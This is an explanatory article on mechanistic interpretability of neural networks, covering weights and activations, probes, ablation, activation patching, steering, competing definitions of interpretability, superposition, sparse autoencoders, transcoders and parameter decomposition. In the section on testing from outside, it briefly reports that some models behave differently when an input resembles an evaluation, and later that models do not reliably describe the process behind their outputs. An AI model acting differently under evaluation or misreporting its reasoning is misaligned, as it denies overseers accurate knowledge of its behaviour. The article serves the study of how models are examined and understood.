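# What model interpretability is, and whether it should serve to repair and improve models

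## What is inside a neural network, and how can it be examined?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, in terms people can understand. These models are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers inside it. Anyone who has a network's file can look at those numbers. Explaining how they produce the outputs is much harder, and nobody can yet do it fully for a large language model (a network that continues text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude).

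Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and the computation they carry out. In its strongest form, it is reverse engineering, an attempt to recover the algorithm that a trained network has learned. Many researchers hope it will make AI systems safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two further reasons for the research, which are scientific curiosity and the chance to learn something from a model, such as a way of playing chess that its developers never anticipated.

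### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. In the simplest common version, it outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Two such neurons are enough to compute "exclusive or", a standard classroom exercise that Cinar and Gaussier (2020) set out in their lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, just as a hallway lamp with two switches might be lit when exactly one of them is up. In one solution, neuron A adds the two inputs. Neuron B adds them and subtracts 1, but gives 0 if the result is negative. The network's output is A minus twice B.

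| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the fixed multipliers, which are 1 on each of the four connections from a switch to a neuron, 1 from A to the output, and −2 from B to the output. The constant −1 in neuron B also comes from training, and people usually count it among the weights. The activations are the numbers in the columns for A and B, which the network computes again for each input. One sentence can fully explain this network: A counts the raised switches, B detects when both are up, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count.

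### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are a type of network called a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout of transformers in a form that many later interpretability papers follow. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed for that token. The model keeps one vector per token and updates it at each layer, and researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers.

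Each layer has two steps, and each step computes something from the running vectors and adds the result back to them. First, several attention heads working side by side move information from one token's vector to another's. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons much like the two in the lamp network, processes each token's vector separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) attributes to the MLP layers most of the work of extracting features, the properties of a text that a model represents internally. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's running vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final position has access to the whole text.

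In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a simple example in which a model should continue "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" into the running vector at "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and adds a vector that raises the score of "Prize". Researchers use the word "circuit" for connected parts like these that together carry out one identifiable task. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that real circuits are typically much messier.

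Addition makes the design convenient to study. Every head adds its own term to the running vector, and so does every MLP neuron. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a neuron's term as a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one term and run the rest of the model. But reading the vector entry by entry is unlikely to work, because far more neurons add to it than it has entries. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the vector outnumber its entries by a hundred to one.

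### A program that nobody wrote

During training, a procedure runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so nobody decides that a certain neuron should respond to "Nobel Peace".

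In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code with names and comments for human readers, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a string of instructions that a processor can run but hardly anyone can read. A network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A reverse engineer who has only the binary must work out which parts of memory belong together as one variable, and then what each variable represents. Someone studying a network must do nearly the same with its activations.

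The comparison also gives a reason to think the job is possible. Nobody can test a network on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 different texts of just ten tokens. Reverse engineers can't test ordinary software on every input either, but they can still work out what it does because the code is a finite description of its behavior on all inputs. A network's weights are also such a description, though a very long one.

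Olah himself named one important limit of the analogy in a talk titled *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Every ordinary binary once had source code, but nothing like it ever existed between a network's training objective and its weights. So there is no designer to ask about the plan, and no original to check a reconstruction against.

A network may have no readable version. People write source code so that other people can read it, but ordinary training rewards correct prediction, not legibility. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, point out that what a network represents need not match any human concept. Their example is adversarial images, which fool a network through changes too small for a person to notice. One interpretation is that the network relies on patterns that are useful for prediction but meaningless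 to people. If so, even a correct translation of the network might be impossible to follow. Olah is more hopeful. He guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone with no prior knowledge of it, but he argues that a task can be far from trivial and still be possible.

### Testing from outside, examining from inside

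Testers usually evaluate AI models by giving them inputs and scoring the outputs, without examining the models' internals. The advantages are that testers don't need access to the weights and that they measure the behavior users will encounter.

The lamp example shows where testing falls short. In a second network, neuron A computes switch 1 minus switch 2, neuron B computes switch 2 minus switch 1, both again with a floor of zero, and the output is their sum. This network gives the same four outputs as the original, so testing with each switch either up or down cannot distinguish them. But with both switches halfway, at 0.5, the original outputs 1 because it adds the switches, while the second outputs 0 because it compares them. Someone who had read the weights could have predicted this difference without running either network.

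That difference matters more in large models. Barez and colleagues note that, of two models with identical scores, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. They add that test questions leak into training data, and that some models behave differently when an input resembles an evaluation. Examining a model's internals might settle such cases, but the researcher must be able to record and change its activations, and outsiders often lack that access to a deployed model.

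### Probe, ablation, activation patching, steering

Much of the work in later sections uses four operations. A probe only reads activations, while the other three intervene on them. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes intervening as running the network up to some activation, editing or replacing it, and letting the run resume. Results from any of the four are easy to overstate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that information can be present in a model, and disturbing the place where it is found can change the output, without the model using that information to produce its answer.

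A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. To learn whether a model registers the language of a text, a researcher could record its running vectors for a thousand English and a thousand French sentences and train a probe to sort them. The usual kind, used for instance in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe's success on fresh examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it in the same way. In the original lamp network, a probe on neuron A alone would detect "both switches up" without error, since A reaches 2 only then, but neuron B turns the lamp off.

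**Ablation** removes or neutralises an internal part to see what changes, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Fixing neuron B at zero changes the output for two raised switches from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three rows unchanged. Such a change shows that the output depends on the part for those inputs, but not what the part contributes. In a language model, the damage may come from losing something that all fluent text requires. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, cautions that it can push a model into states that never arise in normal use. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the task, and then take over much of its work (about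 70% in one study they cite).

**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which parts matter. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the output of one MLP layer with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the test for every other layer. The choice of sentences determines what the experiment can detect. If the saved activations came from an Italian translation, the experiment would trace the language of the text instead.

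The direction of copying also matters, because copying from a run on the wrong input into a run on the right one tests whether a part is necessary, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the wrong input, the necessity test identifies both the head and the neuron, but the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron. Neither result extends beyond the kinds of text in the experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also demonstrates, with a constructed counterexample, that a successful patch can work through parts that play no role in the unmodified model.

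**Steering** adds or subtracts a vector from a model's activations to change its behaviour while it runs. A researcher might take the average difference between activations on honest and on dishonest statements and add it during every answer, hoping to make the answers more honest. If the answers change, the vector can influence behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector to control honesty. Adding it may also have other effects. In the lamp network, adding 0.5 to neuron B lowers the output for one raised switch from 1 to 0, as intended, but it also lowers the outputs for no raised switches and for two to −1, a value the network never produced before.

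### Two senses of "patching"

In ordinary software a patch is a repair, and people who ask whether interpretability can "patch" a model usually want to know whether it can help remove a fault, such as a wrong fact or a harmful habit, and leave the rest of the model intact. Activation patching, by contrast, is an experiment. The copied numbers last for one run, and the model is unchanged afterwards. *Weight Patching* applies the word to weights, also for the purpose of locating a mechanism. From here on, "repair" means removing a fault from an existing model, and "patching" refers only to the experiment. Ablation and steering can be used for experiments or repairs, since engineers may keep a change that they first made as a test.

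The one-sentence account of the lamp network's two neurons clearly counts as understanding it. For a model with billions of weights and no source code to compare against, it is much less clear what should count as understanding. Whether researchers should judge that understanding by what it lets people fix is also an open question. Many in the field have assumed that knowing how a model works makes it safer, an assumption Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

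## What do researchers mean by interpretability?

Researchers have no generally accepted definition of interpretability. A picture that highlights the pixels a model relied on, for example, counts as interpretability under some definitions but not others.

### Transparency and after-the-fact explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, looked at how machine-learning papers used the word "interpretability" and concluded that it had no formal technical meaning. Authors called their models interpretable without defining the term, and their motives and methods had little in common. Lipton sorted the meanings into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc explanations, produced after training, give useful information about a model or its predictions, often without revealing how the model works.

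Transparency comes in several kinds. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and carry out every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the two-neuron lamp network, but no one can do it for a language model. If the model's running vectors have 4,096 entries and its MLP layers have the usual four neurons per entry, computing the inputs to a single layer's neurons takes about 67 million multiplications per token. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, a person would need just over two years.

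A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Neuron A, for example, counts the raised switches. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns what we can establish about the training procedure, such as whether it always arrives at one particular solution. The lamp network is otherwise simple, but it lacks algorithmic transparency because two different networks fit the same four rows of data perfectly.

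Lipton used these distinctions to dispute the popular claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with very many inputs can be harder to step through than a compact neural network.

Lipton's post-hoc group includes highlighted images, verbal justifications, and lists of similar cases ("this tumour resembles these others"). He thought that human decisions are interpretable only in this way, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. For the same reason, post-hoc explanations can mislead. Lipton mentions admissions officers who credit a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender, and he thought that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people could end up with models that give similarly misleading explanations. He recommended that anyone who calls a model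 interpretable should say in which sense, and give evidence for that sense.

### "Understandable terms to a human"

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) replaced Lipton's list with a single definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This covers explanations of a whole model, such as which main features it uses to predict how galaxies form, and explanations of one decision, such as why a loan was refused. The definition excludes very little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of "explain" remained elusive, so they specified how to measure the result.

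Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding of their three kinds of evaluation "application-grounded". It tests explanations with real users doing their jobs. Doctors, for example, might diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations while the experimenter checks whether they catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the model's explanations compared with ones written by people.

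Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with lay participants. An experimenter might show participants an explanation and a new input, then ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who understands the one-sentence account of the lamp network should answer that two raised switches give 0. In a harder version, the experimenter asks what change to the input would produce a different output.

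In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score a formal property that stands in for a good explanation, without testing anything on people. For example, they might measure the size of a decision tree, a model that works through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and give smaller trees better scores. This is inexpensive, but an explanation can score well even if nobody understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend the method mostly for kinds of models that experiments with people have already validated.

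### Reverse engineering and the word "mechanistic"

Reverse engineering, as in Olah's comparison with a compiled program, is a narrower and more demanding goal, and researchers may pursue it even if no user has asked for an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those proposals. If a test fails, they have to revise the description or divide the network differently.

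*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes an early result of this kind. Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that a network trained only to classify photographs had formed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and combined them to detect cars. This finding explains how the network handles cars in general, which an explanation of its output for one photograph could not do.

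Researchers soon applied the label "mechanistic" beyond such work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, a mechanistic study must make a causal claim, for example that a certain attention head makes the model continue "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies, including one that only reads activations with a probe. In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to the work of a particular movement of researchers, and in the broad cultural sense it refers to the entire field of interpretability.

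Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this confusion to a divide between that movement and an older community that studied the interpretability of language-processing systems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the quarrel in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The movement published much of its early work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. When its members turned to academic venues, many language-processing researchers accused them of rediscovering existing methods. The members replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms went deeper. Probing is an example of the overlap, since many people now class it as mechanistic although it existed long before that label.

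The label is therefore a poor guide to how much work exists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 items from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers whose authors don't use the term.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

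Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to replace the cultural senses with a technical test, under which an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system, in which other software chooses each token from the network's scores and may also run web searches or combine several models. "The assistant got the date right because it looked it up" explains that larger system, so it isn't a model-level explanation, even if it is true and useful.

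"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone who says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. Each step has a cause, but the aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled space, does not exist. This criterion is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody observes a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle for a theory to predict new observations successfully if the things it describes were not at least roughly real. The aether is an awkward example for this argument, because nineteenth-century physicists made very successful predictions with theories that assumed it.

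A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" is true but leaves out the steps. A correlation also falls short. Ice cream sales and shark attacks are correlated, for example, but both may rise because of hot weather. Appeals to a general law ("all metals expand when heated") or to a purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") don't qualify either. By this standard, "the model keeps track of politeness in order to please its users" is not a mechanistic explanation, even if it is true.

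An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim "This neuron detects deception, except when the model is hiding its deception" is not falsifiable, because it fits whether the neuron is active or inactive.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that work outside their definition may still be valuable. A more serious problem is that none of their four criteria refers to a person. A record of every multiplication a network performs on one input seems to satisfy all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that such a record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Meeting their criteria can therefore show that an explanation is mechanistic, but not that it would help anyone understand the model better.

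### Three points of disagreement

Lipton's categories and Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition allow interpretability to mean understanding either a whole model or one of its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made a particular decision from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how it solved a general class of problems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka similarly use "explainability" for understanding outputs and "interpretability" for understanding internal workings, though they acknowledge that usage varies. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a model on a chosen set of sentences, so their result covers more than one output but much less than the whole model.

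Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A strict reading of this definition would exclude most of the field because, as they note, most current research completes only part of this process, such as finding where a model stores a feature.

Sharkey and colleagues use a broader definition that includes both reverse engineering and "concept-based" work, in which researchers start with a human concept and look for a part of the network that matches it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based work because it doesn't supply the causal steps.

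Some of the disagreement is only about words. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc because the researcher starts with a finished model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that it is post-hoc because they use the term for explanations that merely fit a model's behaviour. Both pairs would describe the work in much the same way.

Sharkey and colleagues include a purpose in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They say it seeks to understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to accomplish concrete scientific and engineering goals. They also define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of those mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control.

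Prediction alone is enough to meet this definition. Someone who reads the lamp network's weights and correctly predicts its output with both switches halfway up has understood it in this sense, without repairing anything. But the definition also includes cases that a reverse engineer would reject. If a researcher knows only that a certain vector affects honesty, and uses it to control a model reliably, that might count as understanding even though nobody has recovered an algorithm.

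The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper went further in 2023, arguing that for an engineer, "interpretability" doesn't refer to a special class of tools. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, by contrast, leave purposes out of their definition, although they describe safety and trust as the field's primary goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position in between. Their criteria don't mention a purpose, but they argue that the best explanation depends on what its reader wants to do. Someone who plans a crude intervention needs a less precise explanation than someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe.

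### Five cases

The differences are easiest to see when each definition meets the same five examples. Two are the circuit and the linear probe, which is the usual kind of probe. The other three are:

- A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that would change the output most if they changed slightly.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.
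- A model trained to be readable might be a small decision tree, or a network that must first state its input in human concepts ("striped", "four legs") and then classify the animal from those alone.

| Case | Lipton | Saphra and Wiegreffe's technical senses | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Post-hoc | Doubtful, as it describes the input | Explainability only | Not mechanistic: no causal steps inside the model | Separate line of research |
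| Linear probe | Between his two groups | Broad sense only | Part of the job | Not mechanistic: a correlation | Mechanistic (concept-based) |
| Circuit | Transparency of one part | Both, if experiments support a causal claim | Mechanistic | Mechanistic, if it meets all four criteria | Mechanistic |
| Chain of thought | Post-hoc | Neither, as it is output | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic: system-level | Not mechanistic by itself |
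| Readable model | Transparent, if small enough | Depends on what researchers then examine | Interpretable by design | Separate kind | Separate line of research |

Lipton wrote before chains of thought came into use, and several other entries also apply a definition to a case its authors did not discuss. The table has no column for Doshi-Velez and Kim because they would accept all five, provided people understood the result.

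A saliency map, which scores the importance of each part of an input, can be useful even though it is not a mechanistic explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A map that highlighted the fingers would alert a developer to this without identifying any internal part of the model. But Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different map, so a developer should not infer a general rule from one picture. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists repeated findings that methods that score importance in this way do not consistently reflect what a model computes. It raises similar doubts about probes.

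Researchers disagree most about probes, because a probe provides only half of what a mechanistic explanation requires. It links an internal state to something people can name, but not to the model's output. If an ablation then links that state to the output, the combined result begins to look like part of a mechanism.

The table may make chains of thought look more superficial than they are. A language model takes its own earlier tokens as input when it produces the next one, so a written step can be part of what causes the answer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models do not reliably describe the process behind their outputs. Checking whether a particular chain of thought describes that process accurately would require comparing it with something else, perhaps the activations.

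Designing a model to be readable avoids the need to translate a finished network, but the resulting model often performs somewhat worse. It also may not be readable, since, as Lipton points out, a decision tree can grow so deep that nobody can follow it. Sharkey and colleagues list networks that are easier to take apart as a possible aid to reverse engineering, so this approach would complement mechanistic interpretability more than compete with it.

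### Whose understanding counts?

Nearly every definition of interpretability mentions humans, but few say which ones, even though the intended audience affects what counts as success. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) already asked to whom explanations would be accessible, comprehensible and useful.

If the human is any person, the standard is high and the explanation must be short. This is the natural reading when the law is involved. Lipton discusses European rules under which people affected by an automated decision could demand an explanation and contest the decision. A diagram of attention heads would not help a rejected loan applicant do that.

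Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the right explanation to depend on the user's expertise and available time. A doctor at a bedside needs an explanation that takes seconds to absorb, while a scientist may be willing to study a model for hours. Experts also group facts into larger units, so the same explanation is in effect shorter for them. A clinician can take in "developmental disorder" as one idea, where a layperson would need several.

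It also matters what the person is an expert in. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Anyone can understand the sentence "asthma lowers the predicted risk", but it takes some knowledge of hospitals to see that using the model to decide who gets treatment would withdraw the care that kept those patients alive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers need only minimal knowledge of proteins to interpret a protein model. That may be right for describing what a model does, but it is much less plausible for judging whether the model should do it.

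In mechanistic work, the human who interprets the model is usually an expert in neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Humans can understand this algorithm, but most would need to study the mathematics first.

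Under the most generous reading, the expert has software and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this reading in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, with the help of memory devices, cognitive tools and well-made explanations. They conjecture this without arguing that it is true. It would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", their term for concepts that nobody can translate into human terms, however good the tools are.

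Help from software also needs a limit, or the requirement would exclude nothing. A computer can store the full record of a network's calculations and answer questions about any number in it, yet few people would say that the computer's owner understands the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on how many inputs the explanation covers. If the length grew with the square root of the number of weights, for example, a model with a hundred times as many weights would need an explanation only ten times as long. This rule excludes the full record, but an explanation could satisfy it and still be far too long for one person to read.

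### Still no formal definition

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), a survey of theoretical work on neural networks, reports that researchers in mechanistic interpretability still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though it mentions a recent proposal based on causality. According to the survey, many researchers instead assume informally that activations hold the variables of a computation, called features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms people can understand to some degree.

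Everything in that list depends on the features, and Simon and colleagues consider defining them precisely an open problem in deep-learning theory. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, describe features as any interpretable properties encoded in neurons. This works as a rough description, but it cannot be used to define interpretability because it assumes we already know what "interpretable" means.

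## Into which units should a network be translated?

A reverse engineer has to divide a network into parts before describing what any part does. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so people can only hope to understand a network through parts they can think about one at a time. Researchers have proposed several kinds of parts, usually to fix a fault in an earlier proposal.

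### Neurons and superposition

Every network is already divided into neurons, so researchers tried those first. Some neurons have a clear meaning, like the window and wheel detectors in the image model that Olah studied. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both Korean text and legal citations, for example, its activation alone doesn't show which one the model has detected. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem in attention heads and in the neurons of real brains.

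The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Suppose a model has to track three features, A, B and C, in a vector of two numbers. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To store several features at once, the model adds their vectors. To read one back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

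| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C should be 0 but are −0.5. This error is called interference. Setting negative readings to 0, as the lamp network's neurons do, removes it. When A and B are both active, this correction is not enough, because the readings for A and B are still half of what they should be. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

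The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with at least one of them have two or more. If each occurs independently on half of all tokens, that share is about 57%.

The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first of the two stored numbers changes when A, B or C becomes active, so if we treated that number as a unit, it would respond to all three. Vectors in real models contain far more numbers. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, each scaled to length 1, typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, so a model could store many more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two.

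Superposition also makes some older statistical tools inadequate. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset, cannot return more directions than the vector has entries. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason researchers moved on to other methods.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, the natural unit is a direction in activation space. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more intense, and a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent all of them this way. They consider the weak version well supported but cite work showing that the strong version is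 false for some models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for these directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its standard form, which in simplified notation is:

- Encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Df + c
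- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a table of weights E, adds constants b, and applies a function σ that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, f, has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these numbers should be zero. The decoder multiplies each number by that feature's direction, a column of D, then adds the products and constants c to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x.

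Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss, which has two terms, small. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, so it keeps the SAE accurate. The second is a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, S(f) is the sum of the numbers in f, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts.

The three directions from the earlier example can serve as a dictionary. Let E and D both contain A, B and C, let the constants be zero, and let λ be 0.1. If the activation is (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the floor turns these into f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × A, which is (2, 0), so the reconstruction error is 0 and the penalty and the loss are both 0.2. Since A, B and C add up to zero, f = (3, 1, 1) would also give a perfect reconstruction, but its penalty would be 0.5. The loss is therefore lower for the description with a single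 active feature.

The penalty also makes training push feature strengths below their true values. With f = (1.95, 0, 0), for example, the reconstruction is slightly wrong, but the total loss falls to 0.1975. A common variant, the TopK SAE, avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest numbers in f and setting the rest to zero.

An SAE is trained without being given a list of features to find, so researchers or language models read the texts on which each feature is most active and propose a label. Many labels are convincing, but SAEs still reconstruct the network's activations only roughly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

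### Circuits and transcoders

To get from a list of features to an algorithm, researchers have to trace how the features affect one another within a circuit. In the invented "Nobel Peace" example, a circuit might connect a feature for "Nobel" to a feature for the whole phrase, which then raises the score for "Prize".

SAEs make it hard to see how features before an MLP layer connect to features after it. A researcher can train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, but thousands of neurons lie in between. Each neuron may be on or off depending on the text, so the effect of a feature in the first SAE on a feature in the second changes from one text to the next.

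A transcoder replaces an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder and is trained to keep few features active, but each of its features reads along one direction and writes along another. Suppose an earlier feature writes (1, 0) into the running vector and a later one reads along (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so when the earlier feature has strength 2, it adds 1.6 to the later feature's input. Apart from any rescaling of the vector between layers, this factor of 0.8 is the same for every text, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Attention remains a difficulty because the tokens that attention heads copy from vary with the text.

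The drawback is that the circuit then partly describes the transcoder rather than the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that such methods imitate a network using functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that do the computing. They say this also makes it hard to know which weights to edit for a desired change, or to predict how the model will behave on texts unlike those studied.

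### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts. In the lamp network, one such part is the table of weights from the two switches to the two neurons. All four weights are 1, so the table is a single instruction to add the switches and send the sum to both neurons. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one because it reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction. In the second lamp network, which compares the switches, the rows of the table are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is also a single instruction, which takes the difference between the switches and sends it to neuron A and its negative to neuron B. The two networks gave identical outputs in all four tests, but this method describes them differently.

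A large table of weights is a sum of many such instructions, and there are infinitely many ways to split it up. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which searches for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed in as small a number as possible for each input. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that developed the method, reports that it largely worked on toy networks with known mechanisms, but needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. It also required a lot of memory, because each component took up as much as the whole network.

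*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the components much smaller by using rank-one pieces of single weight tables. It also changed the test of whether an input needs a component. A small extra network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between that importance and 1, so a component with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same despite these changes, and a penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

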